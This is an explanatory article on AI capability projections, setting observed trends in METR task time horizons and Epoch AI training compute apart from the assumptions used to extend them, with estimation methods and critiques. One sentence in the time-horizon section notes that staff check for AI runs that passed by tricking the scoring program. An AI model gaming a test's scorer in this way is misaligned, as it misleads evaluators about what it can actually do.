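# Separating observed trends from projection assumptions in disputes over AI capabilities

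## The parts of an AI capability projection

An AI capability projection states what AI systems would be able to do at a future date if named conditions held. Researchers usually build one by fitting a trend to measurements of past systems and extending it, so a reader can accept all the measurements and still reject the projection.

Two papers from 2025 show how the same trend can lead to different projections. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave AI systems the same tasks. They found that the length of task the best systems could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate continues, it will reach a month of human work (167 hours) around the middle of 2029. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025)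 accepted this trend but projected 2033, because they assumed that growth in computing power would slow late in the decade, as OpenAI's spending projections implied.

An *observed trend* is a summary of past measurements, such as a growth rate over stated years, together with the choices that went into computing it. A *projection* is what would follow if named conditions held. A *forecast* is what its author expects to happen, so it includes a judgement about the conditions. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a prediction that contains all three. In January 2026, the best system METR had measured could do five-hour tasks about half the time. That task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which is an observed trend. At that pace, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, which is a projection. Cotra forecast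 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40, because growth might recently have sped up.

A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would change the conclusion, so the same assumption can be load-bearing for one claim and not for another. Suppose Kwa and colleagues had overstated every task length by a factor of ten. That is about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the projected dates would move back by about 23 months. This delay would invalidate a claim about 2030 but not one about the late 2030s.

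### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every d months (its doubling time), it equals x₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months.

A hypothetical quantity that stands at 1 in January 2026 and doubles every seven months reaches about 116 by January 2030. If the doubling time lengthens to 14 months from January 2028 onwards, the quantity reaches only about 35 by January 2030. The two paths are identical until January 2028, but two years later the first is more than three times as high as the second.

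Growth rates are stated in several forms, and readers often have to convert between them. *Trends in AI*, a public dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This equals doubling every 5.2 months, or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

Charts of these quantities usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. In the invented example, the slowdown would appear as a bend at 2028, and the line before the bend would not indicate that it was coming.

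### The quantities in dispute and their inputs

Most arguments about AI trends concern one of three quantities. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It measures an input to the system, not the system's capability. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long an AI can work unattended. *Benchmark scores* are results on fixed sets of test questions or tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that any single benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, so it cannot distinguish between weak models that all fail it or between strong models that all ace it. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when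 the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared. Its growth is linear, so people quote it in points rather than doublings.

All three depend on the inputs, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list in the International AI Safety Report as compute, data and algorithms, meaning methods that get more performance from the same computation. Compute in turn depends on money, chips and electric power. Epoch AI's figures show roughly how much spending and better chips each contribute. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year before. Together, these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the observed fivefold growth, although the figures cover different periods. If spending stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would double compute only about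 every 1.7 years. Extending the compute trend to 2030 therefore requires an assumption about budgets, even if it is unstated.

### From measurements to a claim about capability

A projection of this kind has five steps:

1. Raw measurements, such as each system's success rate on each timed task.
2. A summary trend, which reduces the measurements to a growth rate over chosen years.
3. A curve that carries the trend past the last measurement.
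4. Assumptions that the inputs will keep growing as the curve requires.
5. A claim about what AI systems will be able to do.

People who dispute the raw measurements disagree about which tasks to use, which people to time and what counts as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At seven months per doubling, that shifts the date of a milestone by about eight months, which is small compared with the four years between 2029 and 2033.

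Measurements are less reliable for the newest systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The unit is disputed too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) do not challenge the exponential growth, but they estimate that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal distances on the chart need not represent equal amounts of progress.

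The summary trend depends most on which years it covers. METR (2026) computed two doubling times from the same dataset, about 196 days over the whole period and about 131 days for models since 2023, and both are accurate summaries. Going from two-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes 6.4 doublings, which is 3.4 years at the slower rate and 2.3 years at the faster one. People who quote different doubling times may therefore agree on all the facts.

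The next step in a projection is choosing a curve to fit the data. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits (a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date) for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. METR rejects a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, because the data show no sign of slowing. It also notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. This is good reason to describe the past trend as exponential, but much weaker reason to rule out a later slowdown, which a critic can expect while accepting all of the data.

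The assumptions about inputs are where the two papers at the start part company. Whitfill and colleagues treat the time horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also consume compute. Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

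If the growth rate of compute halves, the doubling time of the horizon rises from seven months to fourteen. This rule depends on the paper's explicit assumption that research labour, human or artificial, is not what limits algorithmic progress. The assumption excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods so fast that progress keeps accelerating without extra chips.

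In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect progress to be faster than the straight-line trend because AI systems will take over AI research, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues set aside. They forecast that sometime in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones working without AI, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their main evidence is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If that estimate is roughly right, compute is not the only input that matters, and the 2033 date loses some of its support. The estimate does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself. An appendix to the earlier paper adds research labour to the model and recovers the same rule as long as labour and compute grow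 at similar rates, so much of the dispute is about whether AI labour will grow faster than compute.

Adding more trend lines does not settle a dispute about inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says one strength of extrapolation is that independent trends in compute, benchmarks and task length can corroborate one another. But if growth in compute drives the other two trends, the three are not very independent, and a shortage of money or power could slow them all at once.

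People can agree on the earlier parts of a projection and still disagree on the claim about capability. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two camps with opposed views of the coming decade listed what they agreed on. One camp had published a scenario of runaway progress, and the other had argued that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. Both thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and both saw a gap between benchmark scores and useful work. They disagreed about the size of that gap. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of the second camp, expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

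Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure that gap. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison depends on converting a capability index to a time horizon, and the conversion may account for some of the difference. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years at the seven-month rate. METR itself also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

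Suppose an assessment gives only the last step, that AI systems will complete month-long software projects by 2030. One critic doubts that investors will keep funding AI development. Another thinks they will, but considers the test tasks too tidy to be good evidence about real projects. Both reject the forecast, but evidence that would answer one critic's objection wouldn't address the other's. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a supporter may be counting on steady growth in compute or on AI that speeds up its own development.

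The error bars on a projection can leave out most of its uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval about two years wide for when AI will be able to do month-long tasks. The interval reflects the limited number of tasks and models, variation between runs, and choices of method. They say it leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty. Repeating the dates without that warning makes the projection look more certain than they think it is.

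Stating the steps separately also helps readers find the error when a forecast misses. By March 2026, METR had estimated a newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. Because Cotra gave the starting figure, the doubling rate and the adjustment, readers can see that the growth rate was probably wrong. Measurement noise could also explain the miss, since the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

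## How training compute figures are produced

People on all sides of these disputes accept that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers seldom publish how many operations a training run took, so researchers have to estimate most of the data points behind this figure. The growth rate also depends on which models and years they include.

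### Estimating a single training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One is to count operations. A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text (a word or part of a word), the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

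training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens that the model sees more than once count each time. For models that activate only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

Google's original 2017 Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens in training. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the compute layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The formula's estimate is higher because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic.

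The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, so large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who summarised both methods in 2022, recommended assuming 30% for large language models but said they were uncertain about the figure.

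OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020, shows how the hardware method works. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, the estimate is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

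The utilisation and the 16-bit format are both assumptions. At 50% utilisation, the result would be 1.35 × 10²². When utilisation is the only guess, Epoch AI has 90% confidence that an estimate is accurate to within a factor of three. For ImageGPT, that range would be 2.7 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²². A wrong guess about the number format could add to the error. For MedBERT, which also ran on a V100, the missing details about arithmetic could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI's researchers therefore prefer to count operations when they have enough information.

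For every figure, the database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the 8-bit operation is less precise and requires far fewer computing resources. Some of the measured growth therefore comes from a move to less precise arithmetic. The database records fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, in a separate column.

### How the choice of models and years changes the growth rate

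Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* calculates the growth rate of training compute in several ways, using data up to May 2024. It counts a model as notable if it was highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, was historically important or had many users. It counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
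|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Top 10, all types of AI | From 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | From about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo systems | From about 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top 10 language models | From about mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

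Over four years, 4.1-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 280, fivefold growth by 625, and 9.5-fold growth by more than 8,000.

The 9.5-fold rate accurately summarizes those years but is a poor basis for a projection because it reflects a one-time catch-up. Language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds and caught up with them around 2020. Growth among the largest language models then slowed to about fivefold a year.

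The start year matters for the frontier as well. Growth in the top ten slowed in the late 2010s. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early researchers had been using far less computing power than was available, so they could expand quickly until training runs reached about 10²² FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. The recent rate also depends on whether the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Excluding them is reasonable because they have little in common with current models, but doing so raises the rate from 3.3 to 4.2.

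By contrast, the number of top models in the sample hardly affects the rate. Any number from 5 to 20 gives one between 5.15 and 5.44 since 2010. An older definition of the frontier, based on how far a model stood above the average for its time, gives 3.7 with the same data.

A series of record-holders only is more fragile, because its growth rate can depend on just two estimates. Training GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The record grew 4.3-fold a year between those two models. If the series stops five months earlier at Grok 3, which took almost as much compute, the rate is 4.7. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.3.

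Earlier data can be used to check how well such rates would have worked as projections. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI finds that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates put the largest training run in December 2023 between about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini Ultra, which Google released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is inside the range, but the top of the range is about 15 times the bottom. Rates of four- to five-fold a year match the estimate much more closely, although this is a weaker test because the data behind them include Gemini Ultra.

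More recent publications use slightly different rates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends a trend of 4.6-fold growth a year. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold for notable models since 2010. The current fivefold figure covers the top five language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. These figures are compatible, but anyone making a projection needs to state which one they use.

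The overall rate also combines several sources of growth. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a training run grew 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Training runs cannot get longer indefinitely, so projecting the overall rate forward assumes that the number or speed of chips will eventually grow faster to compensate.

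### Models whose developers disclose little

For many commercial models, developers no longer say how many parameters the model has, how much data they used, or how many chips they ran and for how long. Some give only vague descriptions, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Neither estimation method works well without these details.

Researchers can estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. They take models with known compute, fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, and use the curves to find the compute that would match the model's scores. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known values and estimating them, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method also tends to overstate the compute of newer models, because better algorithms let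 them reach the same scores with less. Figures produced this way cannot be used as evidence that more compute leads to higher scores, because the method is based on that assumption.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It marked nine of the entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries had no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Benchmark scores could not be used to estimate training compute for these reasoning models, because the models also use extra compute when answering.

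The main database, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, grades its records as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning that the compute estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 respectively. Its charts mark speculative records with a small question mark. Models without an estimate are left out of the trend. Missing estimates were already common in 2023, when only 44 of 70 notable models had a compute figure.

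The gap is widest for recent models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. A fivefold annual rate "since 2020" is therefore much better evidence about the first five years than about the last two. If growth had halved to 2.5-fold a year at the start of 2025, the average from 2020 to late 2026 would still be about 4.2-fold, which is within the published interval.

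A company's newest model need not be its largest, as a pause in large initial training runs has shown. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, chose to do more post-training on a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports two explanations for the pause: companies were short of chips, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Both causes would be temporary, and Transformer reports that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier trend.

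### Four quantities that people call "compute"

"AI compute" can refer to the largest training runs, everything one company uses, all the AI chips in the world, or the new chips sold each quarter. These grow at different rates and are relevant to different claims.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5× since 2020 | How far a single model can improve through larger training runs |
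| One company's total compute | About 4× for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | How many experiments a developer can run, if the research share is known |
| World stock of AI chips | About 3× in 2025, probably nearer 2.6× in 2026 | How much AI work the world can do at once |
| New chips sold per quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | Whether supply can support further growth |

Company totals are the hardest to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute that five large developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models) together. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so many of the estimates rely on electricity capacity or spending. OpenAI's total rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents (each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Much of that increase could have gone to serving customers, so it does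 not show that research compute grew fourfold. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that algorithms improve through experiments, so they need a figure for research compute alone.

The newest company figures measure spending on compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in this spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Chips usually improve each year, so growth in spending tends to understate growth in capacity. But the price of renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026, so spending does not convert to capacity at a fixed rate.

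Chip sales add to the world's stock of chips. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, because installation takes time. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock will grow by a factor of about 2.7. This is close to the 2.6-fold annual growth in "compute capacity" that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

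These rates are easy to confuse. Epoch AI has also published a figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which it describes as growth in total available capacity. That figure includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year, so comparing it with the current 2.5 could misleadingly suggest a sharp slowdown. The newer data contain some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

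Slower growth in chip sales does not immediately limit training runs, because leading developers can take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a scenario in which they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's supply unless spending rose enough to speed up chip production. Chip sales are therefore much more useful for predicting the largest training runs of the early 2030s than for predicting next year's.

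## How task time horizons are measured

Outsiders can check time horizons more easily than training compute, because METR, the research nonprofit that measures them, publishes its code and data. Disputes about time horizons are therefore mostly about method and interpretation.

### From a task to a time horizon

METR's test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian count as 79 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six of the tasks take a person only seconds, such as completing one word of code. Another 157 come from a collection called HCAST and include jobs such as setting up a web server. The other five, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

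METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

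Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can produce. Staff check for runs that passed by tricking the scoring program. This gives a success rate for each model on each task.

METR summarises those rates with a logistic curve, which here falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In the formula METR gave in a March 2026 note, rearranged here, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

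success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Each model's h and β are the values that make its observed passes and failures most probable. In this fit, each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

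horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. A hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and β = 2/3 has a 50% horizon of four hours. Its 80% horizon is 4 hours × (1/4)^1.5 = 4 hours × 1/8, or 30 minutes. Under the curve, the model has a 72% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 28% chance of completing a 16-hour task. With β = 1, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be one hour.

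Both horizons are therefore read from one curve, not measured separately. As one of the original paper's main authors pointed out in an earlier note for METR, a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the new successes flatten the whole curve. The formula would also give the invented model a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds, but METR doesn't report such figures, which would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

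A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

METR repeatedly draws random samples of the task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the resulting time horizon estimates gives a 95% interval.

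### How much each choice matters

In the March 2026 note, METR varied the main steps one at a time. The effects were usually largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was closest to the limits of the suite.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
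| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower; 0–60% is possible | Perhaps 20% higher; 0–50% is possible |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Correcting the regularisation error | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Higher, especially for earlier models |

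METR considers the task mix the most important source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. If most tasks of a certain length happen to be of a kind that suits a model, its horizon rises. The published interval accounts for this but not for the other sources of uncertainty in the table.

Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so even a few failures make it fit poorly. A flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one, and there are too few very long tasks to correct it. METR showed the size of this effect by editing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours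 to nine, even though the edited results were strictly better, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian independently found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. They then improved on the shared-slope model by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30.

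The regularisation error had a similar effect to the failures on easy tasks. Regularisation adds a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat.

METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data, the largest values are more likely to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent 50% horizons fell by 10–15%. It also added artificial noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This gave a horizon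 of about seven hours and 40 minutes for Opus 4.6. The method is rough, because adding a realistic amount of noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from just under 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Almost all of the difference came from the RE-Bench problems, which involve making a program or model as fast or as accurate as possible. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work. METR's explanation is that a handful of tasks can change a result this much.

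Some of these corrections are cumulative. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise puts Opus 4.6's horizon at five hours and 20 minutes, the bottom of the published 95% interval. That is less than half the headline figure, but the difference is only about 1.2 doublings, or eight months of progress at the long-run rate.

### Criticisms and replies

The chart became so familiar that people call it simply "the METR graph", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Some criticisms of it concern the time horizon of a particular model, others the growth rate, and others what either number means outside the test.

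One complaint is that the sample is too small. During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Short descriptions of the tasks were public, so a developer could have improved its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to. The paper's author accepts much of this in the note for METR, writing that the number of tasks was adequate at first but "is now becoming a problem". The author replies that the paper set out to estimate a growth rate, and that an error in any one model's horizon matters little when task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000. Time Horizon 1.1 later increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of them.

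Another objection from critics, that the logistic curve itself produces the exponential trend, is weak. METR fits the curve to each model separately, without using its release date, so nothing in the fit forces the results to follow an exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian, who replaced much of the statistical method, call the growth "entirely empirical".

The objection to the tasks themselves is harder to answer. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, argues that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three fifths as hard. The essay also describes a "benchmark bias". Researchers can only build automatic tests for problems whose solutions they know how to recognise, and developers can train AI on those same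 problems. Scores would then overstate what AI can do on other problems.

METR largely agrees about the level of the scores. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and METR found that AI systems do worse on messier ones and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The paper's author adds that avoiding the bias is hard because it would require building more realistic training problems than the AI companies do. In the discussion below the essay, the paper's defenders replied that the trend was similar for messier and tidier tasks, so the gap need not affect the growth rate. The essay's supporters answered that the suite contained no very messy tasks.

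Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the 80%-success time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that holds up, the trend on tidy tasks overstates how quickly AI is improving at real work, as well as how capable it is now, but a few months of one company's data are not enough to establish this.

Another common objection is that the suite covers only software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for computer tasks that depend on reading a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The approach fails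 altogether on some tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and how often its model succeeded. Price ought to reflect the hours involved, and the METR paper leaves the result unexplained.

METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Someone already familiar with the code would finish sooner, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing the same work in an ordinary job. Discarding failed attempts makes the times too short, because an attempt abandoned after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for unrelated reasons. When ErnestScribbler counted them, horizons rose by 28–47%. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen average task times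 by about 25%. These choices change what "a four-hour task" means, but they don't change the doubling time if they affect short and long tasks by the same proportion.

Very long horizons are hard to define because most projects that take people months involve working with others, and none of METR's tasks do. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who receives regular feedback, or one who works alone for three years. The METR author says there is no right answer, which is a serious problem for claims about tasks that take months or years.

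### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to four

When Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of seven months, they noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. Later estimates are shorter partly because analysts began counting from later dates. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

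METR also changed its task suite. It reports that the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days with the original suite and 89 days with the new one, Time Horizon 1.1, a reduction of 18%. A new suite increases the estimated growth rate when it raises the horizons of newer models by more than those of older ones. The start date makes a larger difference. On the new suite, METR's doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. These equal about 17-fold, 7-fold and 3.6-fold growth per year.

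*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new suite, summarizes the growth as about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

Trends with later start dates also depend more on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. Suppose the long tasks take people half as long as METR assumes, and the newest horizons are twice as high as they should be as a result. Halving those horizons would remove one doubling from each trend. The trend from 2019 to the start of 2026 contains about 13 doublings, so its doubling time would lengthen from 196 days to about 212. The trend since 2023 contains only about eight, so its doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 150. Growth would still look faster after 2023, but by a smaller margin.

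METR could instead have underestimated growth if it assigned its most skilled people to its hardest tasks, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this.

### Measurements since the suite saturated

A suite saturates when the best models pass so many of its tasks that it can no longer separate them. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* described the new version as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. At that point, METR had published no horizons for several other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the chart was not a full record of the frontier.

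*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and leaves out models above the 16-hour limit. This removes the least reliable figures, but also the models with the highest scores. If growth has sped up, a trend fitted to the remaining models will tend to understate it.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first major update since then, with tasks much longer than any in the old suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range that Cotra gave in January for the end of the year. With a 196-day doubling time, horizons starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would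 not have reached 40 hours until early 2027. This comparison favours the faster rate, but it is approximate because the new figure comes from a different set of tasks and the 12-hour figure was very uncertain.

Some press accounts obscured how large the change was. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original chart showed a doubling every four months. A doubling time of 3.6 months is only slightly shorter than that, but it is just over half the seven months in the original paper.

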